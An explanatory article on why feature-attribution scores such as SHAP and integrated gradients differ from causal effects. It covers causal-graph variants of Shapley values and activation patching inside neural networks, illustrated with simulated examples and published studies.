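Scoring each feature on its own association with the outcome avoids the problem because it doesn't condition on a collider. In the breakfast example, carbohydrate would correctly get zero. Martin and Haufe reject this solution because it misses features that matter only in combination. Their example is the product of two coin flips, coded 0 and 1, but the claim is wrong there because learning that one coin shows 1 raises the expected product from ¼ to ½. The claim holds for an outcome that is 1 when the two coins differ. Martin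 and Haufe propose a correction that gives breakfast a score of zero, but it requires knowing the causal graph.

### Features downstream of the outcome

Glucose has a positive attribution in the breakfast example, but a drug that lowered the reading would not remove the diabetes, because the diabetes causes the high reading. Features caused by the outcome are often the best predictors available, and a doctor who wants a diagnosis should use them.

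Vowels (2022), in *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, simulated 10,000 cases from a graph that contains one of these features along with confounders and mediators. (The letters below have no connection with those in the breakfast example.) The variables $A$ and $C$ have no causes, each $U$ is independent noise, and

$$K = A + U_K, \qquad X = C - 2A + U_X, \qquad D = -2X + U_D$$

$$Y = 2K - D + U_Y, \qquad H = 0.5Y + U_H$$

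Two further variables, $F = 3X + U_F$ and $G = D + U_G$, do not affect anything. All eight predictors are strongly correlated with the outcome $Y$. The equations determine the result of a randomised experiment on each variable and the coefficients of the best possible predictive model that uses all eight.

| Variable | Correlation with $Y$ | Effect on $Y$ of raising the variable by 1 | Coefficient in the best predictor |
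| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $H$ | 1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| $D$ | −0.94 | −1 | −0.5 |
| $G$ | −0.93 | 0 | 0 |
| $X$ | 0.92 | 2 | 0 |
| $F$ | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| $C$ | 0.76 | 2 | 0 |
| $A$ | −0.60 | −2 | 0 |
| $K$ | −0.59 | 2 | 1 |

$H$ is a result of $Y$, so setting it to a new value would not change $Y$ at all. A predictor can nevertheless estimate $Y$ in two ways. It can calculate $2K - D$ from the direct causes, with an error of standard deviation 0.2, or it can double $H$, which has an error of the same size. The best prediction averages the two:

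$$\hat{Y} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2K - D) + \tfrac{1}{2}(2H) = K - \tfrac{1}{2}D + H$$

Including $H$ therefore halves the coefficients of both direct causes and gives credit to a variable with no effect. In the simulation, a random forest gave almost all the credit to $H$, both in its SHAP values and in its built-in importance scores. This is understandable because $H$ alone predicts $Y$ with an error of 0.2, and adding $K$ and $D$ would only reduce the error to 0.14.

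Conditional Shapley values make the problem worse, because they also give credit to features that the model does not use. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) notes that conditioning can introduce anti-causal effects (associations that run from an effect back to its cause) and cannot block paths through a confounder.

Leaving out anything measured after the outcome would remove $H$ if the dates are known, but the recorded date of an outcome can be later than its onset. A glucose test usually comes after diabetes has begun but before it is diagnosed, so glucose would look like a possible cause in a dataset that records only the date of diagnosis.

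### Mediators that absorb an earlier cause's credit

The table also contains an error in the other direction. Raising $X$ by 1 would raise $Y$ by 2, and $X$ has a correlation of 0.92 with $Y$, but its coefficient in the best predictor is zero. The whole effect runs along the path $X \to D \to Y$, so $X$ adds nothing to the prediction once the model has $D$. $C$ and $A$ get no credit for the same reason.

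The zero is correct for an experiment that changes $X$ while holding $D$ fixed, because $X$ has no direct effect on $Y$. But people who ask whether $X$ matters usually want to know what would happen if they changed $X$ and let everything else respond. A drug might be able to target $X$ but not $D$, and anyone who chose targets by their attributions would miss $X$.

Vowels removed variables one at a time to see when $X$ would become important. Without $H$, $K$ and $D$ were important in both the linear regression and the neural network, and $X$ had little importance. Without $H$ and $D$, $X$ became important in both. The model still included $G$, a noisy copy of $D$, which Vowels writes might bias the result somewhat. By the equations, the bias is large, because the best predictor is then $2K + X - \tfrac{1}{2}G$, where the coefficient of $X$ is 1, half its true effect. The coefficient reaches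 2 only when $G$ is also removed.

The retention example also contains a mediator. Each additional sales call raises the log odds of renewal by about 0.27, of which 0.035 is direct, 0.105 comes from the customer's extra interactions with the company, and 0.126 from a greater sense of need. Calls and interactions have a correlation of 0.94, and XGBoost relied mostly on interactions, so the scores understated the effect of a call. When Dillon and colleagues trained a model on sales calls alone, the scores came much closer to the true effect. This worked because nothing else in the simulation influences how many calls a customer gets. For a confounded feature such as the discount, the scores would still be wrong even if the model were trained on that feature alone.

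To control for confounders but not mediators, analysts must know which is which. Dillon and colleagues consider controlling the safer option when analysts are unsure, because unnecessary controls tend to hide real effects, whereas missing controls tend to create false ones. This advice overlooks colliders, such as glucose in the breakfast example.

With real data, nobody knows the equations that produced the outcomes, so attributions cannot be checked against them. Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) analysed 7,773 fertility treatment cycles at a Chinese hospital to predict which would lead to a live birth (*Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*). The woman's age had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.494, slightly higher than the 0.451 for embryo quality. But younger women more often produce good embryos, so part of the effect of age probably runs through embryo quality,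 and that part would be counted in the SHAP value for embryo quality. The SHAP values therefore do not show which of the two has the larger total effect on live birth.

Fu and colleagues warn against reading the two scores as independent causal effects. Embryo quality poses a further problem because their five-level variable combines the quality and number of transferred embryos. Level 1 means one embryo that is not of high quality, and level 2 means two of them. "Raising embryo quality by one level" could therefore mean adding a second such embryo or replacing such embryos with a high-quality one, and an experimenter would have to choose one of these changes before measuring its effect.

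### Whether a different kind of model helps

Vowels had used attributions in his earlier research to look for important predictors. He expected that a random forest or a neural network, which can fit almost any relationship, might at least identify the variables associated with an outcome. In a first dataset, where the features were independent and had equal effects, a linear regression, a random forest and a neural network all gave every feature about the same importance.

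In the dataset above, changing the model family changed the scores but did not solve the problem. The neural network, with two hidden layers of 100 units, had its largest Shapley values on $K$, $D$ and $H$, much like the linear regression. The random forest relied on $H$, then on $C$ and $D$ once $H$ was removed, and Vowels found this hard to explain even though he knew the graph. He tentatively preferred neural networks but called this preference largely moot, because a researcher who does not know the graph cannot interpret their scores either.

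The equations show why no other model family would have done better. All models that minimise squared error have the same best prediction, and the more accurate a model becomes, the closer its predictions get to those given by the coefficients in the table. Five of the eight coefficients are zero, including those of three variables with a causal effect of 2 or −2. Removing the forest's own errors would therefore still leave $X$ with no importance.

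The experiment covers only one graph, with linear relationships and little noise around the outcome. If $D$ had been noisier, for example because of poor measurement, an accurate model would also have made some use of $X$. The credit a mediator receives therefore depends partly on how well it was measured, which is unrelated to the effect of either variable.

For exploratory research, Vowels recommends measuring how much information each variable gives about the outcome on its own, or using algorithms that infer parts of the causal graph from patterns of independence. The first method would have found $X$, but also $F$ and $G$, which have no effect. It would not have shown that $K$ has a positive effect. Across the simulated cases, $Y$ falls by about 1.9 for each extra unit of $K$, because $A$ raises $K$ and lowers $Y$ through $X$.

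### Attributions as a source of hypotheses

Many researchers accept that predictive importance differs from causal effect, but defend attributions as a way to find hypotheses. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction* argues for this exploratory use in medicine, though it warns that authors often describe important features as causes of disease without noticing. *Construction of an interpretable prediction model for poor functional outcome*, a study of patients with bleeding deep in the brain, calls its SHAP findings hypothesis-generating rather than confirmatory.

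Using attributions to suggest causal hypotheses is reasonable, because a strong predictor is often a cause, or close to one in the causal graph. In Vowels's data, the three variables with the highest importance scores in the neural network were the outcome's two direct causes and one of its effects. Three experiments would have distinguished the causes from the effect. But a hypothesis needs a test that could refute it, ideally an experiment. A second SHAP analysis of similar patients could not refute it, because the same confounders would produce the same scores.

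A low attribution score is also no reason to rule out a feature as a possible cause. Researchers who use attributions to shortlist causes should know which features could mediate the effects of others, and should fit a separate model without those mediators if they want to find earlier causes. They should also specify what they would change, for whom, and when.

It also matters whether attributions produce better hypotheses than a simpler method would. *Mechanism-informed machine learning for interpretable drug release prediction and virtual formulation intervention* ranked the factors that determine how fast an injected drug is released by SHAP importance, by the strength of simple correlations, and by the estimated effect of changing each factor. SHAP importance had a correlation of 0.761 with the strength of the simple correlations, so much of the information in it was available without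 a model, but a correlation of only 0.021 with the estimated effects. Those estimates came from an assumed causal structure, not from laboratory tests of new formulations, so the disagreement could reflect errors in that structure as well as in the SHAP ranking.

SHAP did better in *Surgery duration*, where four of the ten features with the highest SHAP scores had a statistically significant estimated effect on how long an operation took. The order of importance differed, but the direction of the effects agreed with the SHAP scores. The other six features may have effects that were too small to detect. Neither study randomised the features. A researcher with a limited budget for experiments would also need to know how many real causes a random or correlation-based shortlist of the same length would have contained, and neither study reports this.

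Hypotheses are hardest to keep separate from findings when a study also makes recommendations. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* predicts the risk of cognitive decline and states that the high importance of gait speed does not mean that walking faster would lower the risk. It also links modifiable features such as gait speed to existing intervention guidelines. Following a guideline may be good advice if trials support it, but the SHAP score adds no evidence that it works, because slow walking could be an early effect of the decline that the model predicts.

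## Shapley values computed with a causal graph

The standard value functions do not represent which features influence which others. In the invented housing market, the marginal version ignores the link from upkeep to cat bans, and the conditional version treats it as if it ran in both directions. Several newer methods require the analyst to supply a causal graph of the features, in addition to the model and the data.

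| Method | What changes in the calculation | Question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | average only over orders in which causes come before their effects | What does each feature add to the prediction once its causes are known? |
| Causal Shapley values | $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | How does the average prediction change if somebody sets the real features? |
| do-Shapley values | $v(S) = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$ | How does the average outcome change if somebody sets the real features? |
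| cc-Shapley values | the contribution of $X_j$ to $S$ becomes $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]$ | What does observing a feature reveal about the outcome while somebody sets the others? |
| Causal integrated gradients | a path from a baseline to the input replaces the Shapley formula | At which feature did each part of the change in the prediction start? |

Janzing and colleagues had applied the do-operator only to the numbers entered into the algorithm, which gave them the marginal version of Shapley values. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the real features, so setting a building's upkeep also changes its chance of a ban. For a well-kept apartment with a ban, $v$ in thousands of euros is then 295 with nothing set, 311 with upkeep set, 290 with the ban set and 310 with both set. Upkeep therefore gets +€18,000 and the ban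 −€3,000. The marginal version gives them +€20,000 and −€5,000, and the conditional version gives them +€10,000 and +€5,000.

Heskes and colleagues also divide each score into two parts. The direct part comes from entering the feature's value while the missing features keep their distribution, and the indirect part comes from the change in that distribution. Upkeep has a direct part of +€20,000. Its indirect part is −€2,000 because better upkeep brings more bans.

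These scores combine two of the causal levels, because they measure how intervening on real apartments changes the model's prediction. They describe effects on real prices only if the model's equation is also the one that sets prices.

### How credit moves along a chain

Heskes and colleagues use the example of bicycle rentals, where the season ($X_1$) affects the temperature ($X_2$) and the temperature affects the number of rentals ($Y$). Suppose both features have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and

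$$X_2 = 0.8X_1 + U_2, \qquad Y = X_2 + U_Y$$

A model has learned this correctly and predicts $f(x_1, x_2) = x_2$. On a warm summer day with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the prediction is 1 and the average is 0. Setting only the season to 1 gives an average prediction of 0.8, and setting the temperature to 1 gives 1, with or without the season. The causal Shapley values are therefore

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 - 0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.4, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.8) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0) = 0.6$$

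The season's score is entirely indirect and the temperature's entirely direct. The marginal version, which has no indirect part, would give 0 and 1.

The do-Shapley values are also 0.4 and 0.6, because the model's equation matches the real one. The two methods would give different values for a model that used the season but not the temperature, $f = 0.8x_1$. Its causal Shapley values are 0.8 and 0, but the do-Shapley values stay at 0.4 and 0.6 because they describe effects on rentals rather than on the model's output.

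Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Feige and Rowat proposed in 2019, allow only the order in which the season comes first. The season then gets 0.8 and the temperature gets the remaining 0.2. The original version uses the conditional value function, but the do-operator gives the same result in this chain.

*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) extends integrated gradients by modelling each feature as a function of its causes plus a remainder. As the input moves along the path from 0 to 1, the season accounts for 0.8 of the rise in temperature. The method therefore also assigns 0.8 to the season here, and assigns the remaining 0.2 to the temperature.

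None of these pairs of scores matches the effects of intervening. Moving the season from 0 to 1 raises average rentals by 0.8, and moving the temperature from 0 to 1 raises them by 1. These effects add up to 1.8, but the scores have to add up to 1, so they cannot equal both effects. The effect of setting one feature is given by $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, which the calculation already produces, rather than by the Shapley value.

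Heskes and colleagues illustrate the choice with real data from Washington, D.C. An XGBoost model predicted 6,117 rentals for a day in October 2012 and 6,241 for a day in December, both with a temperature of about 13 °C. Predictions of this size are low for October and high for December. The marginal scores were nearly the same for both days, with most of the weight on temperature. The asymmetric scores put most of the weight on the season, and the causal Shapley values gave weight to both season and temperature.

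*Causal Shapley Values: Exploiting Causal Knowledge to Explain Individual Predictions of Complex Models* suggests that asymmetric scores suit events with a clear order in time, since people tend to blame the root cause, but it does not test any of the explanations on users. Asymmetric scores also have a weakness, which is that adding an arrow to the causal graph can change them even if the arrow has a strength of zero. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is 1. When the output is 1, both features have a Shapley value of ¼. If the analyst adds a zero-strength arrow from the first feature to the second, the asymmetric scores become 0 for the first and ½ for the second, while the causal Shapley values stay at ¼.

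### Diagnosis and prevention in the breakfast example

The difference between explaining a prediction and explaining an outcome matters most when the outcome causes the features. In the breakfast example, neither carbohydrate nor glucose affects diabetes. For the patient with a glucose of 125 and no carbohydrate, the model predicted a 99.8% probability of diabetes, against an average of 15%.

| | Carbohydrate | Glucose | Sum |
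| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional Shapley values | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
| Causal Shapley values | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| do-Shapley values | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley values | 0 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

The causal Shapley values are nonzero for both features because the model uses both. Changing a patient's breakfast or glucose does not change whether the patient has diabetes, so every $v(S)$ is 0.15 and the do-Shapley values are zero. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) proves more generally that a feature with no causal path to the outcome has a do-Shapley value of zero.

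Zero is the right answer for somebody who wants to prevent diabetes, but it is no help to a doctor who wants to diagnose it. Martin and Haufe therefore reject this solution and intervene only on the other features, which they call the context. To score carbohydrate, they observe the breakfast and set the glucose. A glucose level that somebody has set carries no information about diabetes, so the breakfast has nothing to explain away and scores zero. To score glucose, they observe it and set the breakfast:

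$$\phi_G = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.073 - 0.15) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.998 - 0.15) = 0.39$$

The first term is negative because, when the breakfast is unknown, a glucose reading of 125 makes diabetes less likely than average. Once the breakfast is set to zero carbohydrate, the same reading is strong evidence of diabetes.

Glucose gets this credit because it is a symptom, so its score of 0.39 does not measure the effect of changing glucose. The cc-Shapley values also do not satisfy efficiency, because a feature's contribution is no longer the difference between two values of the same function $v$. Here they leave 0.46 of the 0.85 unassigned.

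Some cc-Shapley values agree with an effect. In Martin and Haufe's second simulation, the ordinary scores for body mass index had the wrong sign, and the cc-Shapley values corrected it. Nothing in that graph influences body mass index, so its association with diabetes equals its effect on diabetes. The score alone doesn't distinguish this case from the glucose case, so the analyst has to consult the graph again.

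### Known and learned mechanisms

A causal graph shows which variables influence each other but not by how much. The do-Shapley method, which Jung and colleagues introduced, derives a separate formula for each set of features. If age influences both education and salary, for example, the effect of education is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(e)] = \mathbb{E}_A\bigl[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid e, A]\bigr]$$

where $e$ is the level of education and $A$ is age. The analyst then trains models for the terms of the formula. With $K$ features there can be $2^K$ such formulas.

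*Practical do-Shapley Explanations* replaces them with one learned structural causal model. The analyst supplies the graph and fits each variable as a function of its parents and random noise, until the model reproduces the distribution of the data. To find $v(S)$, a program fixes the features in $S$, simulates the other variables and averages the outcome. The result is correct if the model reproduces the distribution exactly and $v(S)$ is identifiable, meaning that the graph and the observed distribution together determine it.

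The method also avoids some repeated work. In a chain $A \to B \to Y$, setting $A$ does not affect $Y$ once $B$ is set, so $v(\{A,B\})$ equals $v(\{B\})$. Using such equalities made the calculation about ten times faster on small graphs than evaluating every set as it came up, but in a case with 100 variables it reduced the running time only from 26 to 21 minutes.

To test the estimates, the study simulated data from known equations 30 times and calculated the correct do-Shapley values for 1,000 cases each time. Four kinds of learned causal model were given the graph but not the equations. Those that fitted the data better also gave more accurate estimates, and a linear model did badly. Marginal SHAP values differed clearly from the correct ones, as expected, because they measure something else. The conclusions were the same when one common cause was hidden from the models but marked in the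 graph. This is good evidence that the equations can be learned, but only when the graph is correct.

Michiels and colleagues ran a larger benchmark, with 100 to 1,000 features and random graphs. They trained a Lasso on the simulated data and calculated how much the model's prediction would change if a feature moved from its baseline to its actual value and the features it influences changed in response. They then compared the ranking of these prediction changes with the ranking of the attribution scores.

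In the main runs, causal integrated gradients and causal Shapley values both used the true equations. For root features, which have no causes in the graph, causal integrated gradients had a nearly perfect rank correlation with the effects. The correlation was slightly lower for causal Shapley values and much lower for conditional Shapley values and ordinary integrated gradients. The small gap between the two causal methods may partly be sampling error, because the Shapley calculation used only ten random orders of the features, and only four for the largest graphs.

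In a second set of runs, Michiels and colleagues learned the equations from data, and the results for causal integrated gradients hardly changed. They did not test causal Shapley values with learned equations, so the benchmark compares the two methods only when the equations are known, which is unrealistic. Both sets of runs used the correct graph.

Root features are also the easiest case for causal integrated gradients, because their scores include all their downstream effects. The score of a feature in the middle of a chain can be far from its effect. Michiels and colleagues describe a model with two equally important inputs, where $x_1$ completely determines $x_2$. Their method gives $x_2$ a score of 0, which they call correct because $x_2$ has no independent effect. But setting $x_2$ by hand would change the output. They acknowledge that the method may underweight such features, although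 it also ranked the effects better than the other methods when they included all features.

### What a wrong graph does

The same data can fit several graphs. In the rental example, two features have a correlation of 0.8. Either one could cause the other, or a hidden common cause could affect both. The model is still $f = x_2$, and the input is $x_1 = x_2 = 1$. Each cell gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$.

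| | $X_1$ causes $X_2$ | $X_2$ causes $X_1$ | Common cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Asymmetric | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 1 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Causal | 0.4, 0.6 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

Only the causal Shapley values give $X_1$ credit exactly when it influences $X_2$. They are correct only if the analyst chooses the right column, and the analyst could not detect a mistake from any amount of data on these two features.

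A wrong arrow can also reverse the sign of a feature's Shapley value. Suppose an analyst believes that cat bans lead to better upkeep, when well-kept buildings actually tend to introduce bans. Setting a ban then appears to raise the share of well-kept buildings to 90%, and $v$ for the ban alone rises from 290 to 306. With the same data and model, the ban's causal Shapley value changes from −€3,000 to +€3,000.

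Hidden confounders cause similar errors. If nobody recorded upkeep and the graph contains only an arrow from bans to prices, the method treats the observed average of €306,000 for apartments with a ban as the result of imposing one. The do-Shapley value for a ban is then +€11,000, but the correct value is −€5,000. If the analyst marks an unrecorded common cause of bans and prices in the graph, the effect is no longer identifiable and the calculation should stop. This safeguard therefore works for unmeasured confounders only if the analyst suspects them.

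Michiels and colleagues tested how much damage errors in the graph do. They used a simulator of gene activity with a known network of transcription factors, the proteins that switch genes on and off. The goal was to find the factors that drive the simulated cells' development, on a scale from 0 for a random ranking to 100 for a perfect one. With the correct graph, causal integrated gradients scored 97.8. They then changed some of the connections in the part of the network that drives development:

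| Share of connections changed | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removed | 93.3 | 89.5 | 70.4 |
| Reversed | 78.6 | 61.8 | 50.7 |
| False connections added | 96.4 | 95.4 | 93.9 |

They conclude that the graph need not be exactly right. That is fair for missing connections, but reversing just a quarter of the connections lowered performance by 19 points. They suggest that false connections do little harm because the fitted weight is close to zero when two features are unrelated. However, they added false connections at random, whereas a researcher is more likely to add one between two features that are correlated because of a common cause. The fitted weight would then be large. In the rental example with a common cause, a false arrow from $X_1$ to $X_2$ would give $X_1$ a score of 0.8 although it has no effect.

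In another test, removing one of a feature's two causes from the graph raised the median error in the estimated indirect effects from about 29% to between 74% and 79%.

An algorithm can sometimes infer the graph. Martin and Haufe did this for their 3,000 random linear models, and the corrected coefficients no longer showed the bias from colliders. But their algorithm requires linear relationships, non-normal noise and no hidden confounders, and the simulated data met all three conditions. Martin and Haufe write that finding a valid graph generally requires expert knowledge.

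### Why applied researchers use a graph anyway

Biologists often know part of the causal graph before they look at the data. Experiments may have shown that a transcription factor regulates a certain gene, and databases collect such findings. Michiels and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to ignore this knowledge and rank the gene above the factor that controls it. They present their scores as a way to choose candidates for experiments, not as proof of causes.

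Scores that are meant to describe effects in the world depend on causal assumptions even if the analyst leaves out the graph. Heskes and colleagues ask the analyst only to put groups of features in a rough causal order and to state, for each group, whether its correlations come from a common cause or from mutual influence. If all features form one group, their formula gives marginal Shapley values when the features share a common cause and conditional Shapley values when they influence each other. A researcher who interprets ordinary SHAP values causally therefore assumes one of these graphs without drawing it. An explicit graph at least lets other researchers criticise individual arrows.

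This is a good argument for drawing the graph, but the resulting scores are not evidence that the graph is correct. Michiels and colleagues applied their method to blood cells from lupus patients. Some of the cells had been exposed to interferon-β, a signalling protein of the immune system, and a neural network predicted which ones. They took the graph from a database of known regulatory connections and deleted 399 of its 12,136 connections because the method does not allow feedback loops, although genes often regulate each other in loops.

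Causal integrated gradients ranked the transcription factors that appeared to respond to interferon higher than two graph-free methods did. The list of responsive factors came from an algorithm that infers regulatory networks, not from an experiment that disabled them. A method that passes credit to regulators will tend to do well on a test of finding regulators. In the simulated cells, however, the highest-ranked factors changed with the stage of development, so the scores there reflected more than the fixed graph.

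Comparing the rankings with the genes whose activity had changed under interferon gave the opposite result. Of the ten genes that causal integrated gradients ranked highest, 34% to 52% had changed, depending on the cell type, compared with 94% to 100% for the other two methods. Michiels and colleagues explain that regulators often change little themselves. This is plausible, but it means the measured response cannot confirm the ranking.

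The outcome in this study was the exposure, which the experimenters controlled. No gene influenced it, so every gene's do-Shapley value for exposure would be zero, as in the breakfast example. The researchers wanted to know which factors pass the signal on to other genes. To answer that, a biologist would have to disable a highly ranked factor, add interferon and measure whether the other genes still respond.

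## Attributions against interventions inside neural networks

The code of a neural network specifies every connection, whereas biologists seldom know the whole causal graph of a cell. An experimenter can also overwrite any activation and rerun the rest of the network. Researchers can therefore compare the attribution scores of internal parts with the measured effects of intervening on those parts, without assuming a causal graph. The comparison still depends on which replacement activations they use and on whether the attribution method assumes the same ones.

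### What replaces a component

A language model splits text into tokens. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which passes through the model's layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. The model uses the final list to calculate a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

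A much-studied task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". To find out which parts of the model make this choice, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on a contrasting prompt in which the names change places, and save its activations. They then run the original prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the saved one, and record how far Mary's logit moves relative to John's. If $a$ is the original activation, $a + \delta$ the replacement and $M$ the difference between the two logits, the measured effect is

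$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Experimenters can replace a component's activation with one saved from a contrasting prompt (a counterfactual replacement), with zero, or with its mean over many prompts. Suppose a component has an activation of 5 on every prompt and adds twice that to $M$. Setting the activation to zero lowers $M$ by 10, but the mean and the counterfactual replacement change nothing, because both are 5. The model depends on the component's constant contribution, but the component doesn't help it tell the two prompts apart.

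Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduce *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate the important parts of language models. They note that several earlier studies favour counterfactual replacement because it uses only values that the component really takes. Each value is real on its own, but inserting an activation from one prompt into a run on another can still create a combination that never occurs naturally, much like the pasted rows of the marginal value function. Mueller and colleagues also stress that the contrasting prompt largely defines the task. If it replaces Mary with a random third name, the experiment measures how the model picks Mary over that name rather than over John.

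### Estimating the effect from gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the slope of the output at the original activation by the size of the replacement:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M(a)\cdot\delta$$

One backward pass through the network provides the slopes for all components.

Integrated gradients averages the slope along a straight path from a baseline $b$ to the actual values $x$. The score of part $i$ is

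$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b + \alpha(x - b)\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

The slope at a single point can completely miss the effect of replacing an activation. Let $M(a) = \min(a, 1)$, and replace $a = 3$ with 0. The output falls from 1 to 0, but attribution patching estimates an effect of zero because $M$ is flat around $a = 3$. Integrated gradients gives the correct size, $3 \times \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, because it averages the slope over the whole path from 3 to 0, and the slope is 1 on the last third.

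When several parts are attributed at once, integrated gradients can be less accurate than attribution patching, because it moves all of them together. In the AND model $x_1 x_2$ at the input $(1, 1)$, setting one input to zero lowers the output by 1. The slope for each input is also 1, so attribution patching gives exactly the right effect. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ and gives each input ½, as the Shapley value does.

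Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, analyse the error of the slope estimate. If the output is smooth, the error is

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta)$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $M$, which measure its curvature, and $\Phi$ is a smaller remainder. For $M(a) = a^2$, replacing 1 with −1 leaves the output unchanged. The slope at 1 is 2, so attribution patching predicts a fall of 4, and the curvature term adds exactly the missing 4.

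Earlier corrections accounted for this curvature only in the patched component. Zhang and Wang found that most of it arises later, as the changed activation passes through the rest of the network. In three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting with the component's curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The right term requires about three times as much computation as one backward pass. Dividing the replacement into five steps and correcting each one reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B.

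The correction relies on informative curvature at the starting point. In the $\min(a, 1)$ example, the curvature at $a = 3$ is also zero, so a single correction adds nothing. Only a path with enough steps reaches the region where the output changes. Most language models use smooth functions without sharp corners, but a nearly flat region causes much the same problem.

### Every connection in a model of the fly's visual system

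If a network is small enough, an experimenter can measure every effect directly instead of estimating it. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan did this with flyvis, a network of about 45,000 simulated neurons. Its wiring comes from a map of a fly's brain, and its creators trained it to estimate motion from film. All connections from one cell type to another share a single strength, which leaves 604 classes of connection.

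Dhawan replaced each class in turn in ten trained models and measured two behaviours. One is the estimated motion when a striped pattern moves across the model's field of view. The other uses a pattern whose contrast flips as it moves, which makes the models report motion in the opposite direction. The effect of connection $j$ is the share of the behaviour that disappears:

$$e_j = \frac{M - M_{\setminus j}}{M}$$

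Mean replacement can mislead if the mean current comes from the same film that the model is watching, because the mean then carries information about that film. Small sets of connections, typically four or five, appeared to reproduce the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases when such means replaced the currents in all other connections. Only three of those sets contained any route from the model's light-sensitive cells to its output, so the replacement currents had supplied the information about the film. Dhawan therefore took the means from held-out films with motion in other directions.

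For each kind of replacement, *FlyHack* tests scores that assume that same replacement. It also compares scores that assume zeroing with the effects of the other replacements. The table gives averages over the ten models and both behaviours. The last column is the share of the 20 connections with the largest effects that were also among the 20 highest-scoring connections.

| Method | Replacement the score assumes | Replacement in the experiment | Spearman | AUROC | Top 20 found |
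| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribution patching | zero | zero | 0.893 | 0.927 | 0.500 |
| Attribution patching | zero | held-out mean | 0.126 | 0.933 | 0.485 |
| Attribution patching | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.872 | 0.970 | 0.655 |
| Attribution patching | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.788 | 0.961 | 0.570 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | zero | 0.696 | 0.936 | 0.473 |
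| Integrated gradients | held-out mean | held-out mean | 0.475 | 0.947 | 0.505 |
| Integrated gradients | counterfactual | counterfactual | 0.378 | 0.948 | 0.490 |

Scores for zeroing predicted the effects of held-out-mean replacement very badly by Spearman's correlation but well by AUROC. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank the 20 most important connections above the other 584, while Spearman's correlation depends on the order of all 604. A ranking that put the right 20 connections on top and ordered the rest at random would have an AUROC of 1 but a Spearman correlation of only about 0.1. The scores could therefore reach an AUROC of 0.933 while giving almost no information about the order of the other 584 connections.

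Noise among connections with tiny effects doesn't fully explain the low correlation. When Dhawan compared only the connections with large effects, the correlation was still 0.132 for the zeroing scores, against 0.783 for the matched ones. Even with an AUROC of 0.933, an important connection has on average about 39 of the 584 others ranked above it, which is why the top 20 scores contained only half of the right connections.

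Zeroing a connection removes its whole current, while held-out-mean replacement removes only the difference from its usual current. The mismatched score, which estimates the effect of zeroing, is therefore large for a connection with a strong but steady current, like the constant component in the earlier example, even though replacing that current with its mean has little effect. The matched version of attribution patching subtracts the replacement current's contribution from the score.

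Integrated gradients had lower correlations than attribution patching in all three matched comparisons. This fits the AND example, because integrated gradients moved all 604 strengths together while the experiment changed one at a time. Dhawan acknowledges the difference, and a version with 604 separate paths might have done better. Both methods were still better at finding candidates than Dhawan had expected. Before running the analysis, Dhawan expected each to have an AUROC of at most 0.75 for the contrast-flipping pattern in most models, but the averages were 0.94 to 0.95.

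A set of connections with the largest individual effects does not necessarily work on its own. Dhawan also kept the top-ranked connections and set all others to zero. When the ranking used the true measured effects, the models needed a median of 320 connections to reproduce six of eight test films, so even perfect scores for single connections would not have produced a small circuit here. Ranking by integrated gradients also required 320, and ranking by attribution patching required all 604.

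Dhawan repeated some of the tests at the level of whole cell types in all 50 released models, which have the same wiring and training task but different learned connection strengths. One test looked for a small set of cell types that keeps the motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, tuned to roughly the directions they prefer in the full model. The search started from a core of 21 types and succeeded in 25 of the 50 models, after adding 3 to 15 types. One type, Mi1, was in every successful set, but the other members varied. The motion pathway that anatomists describe was enough in only 4 models.

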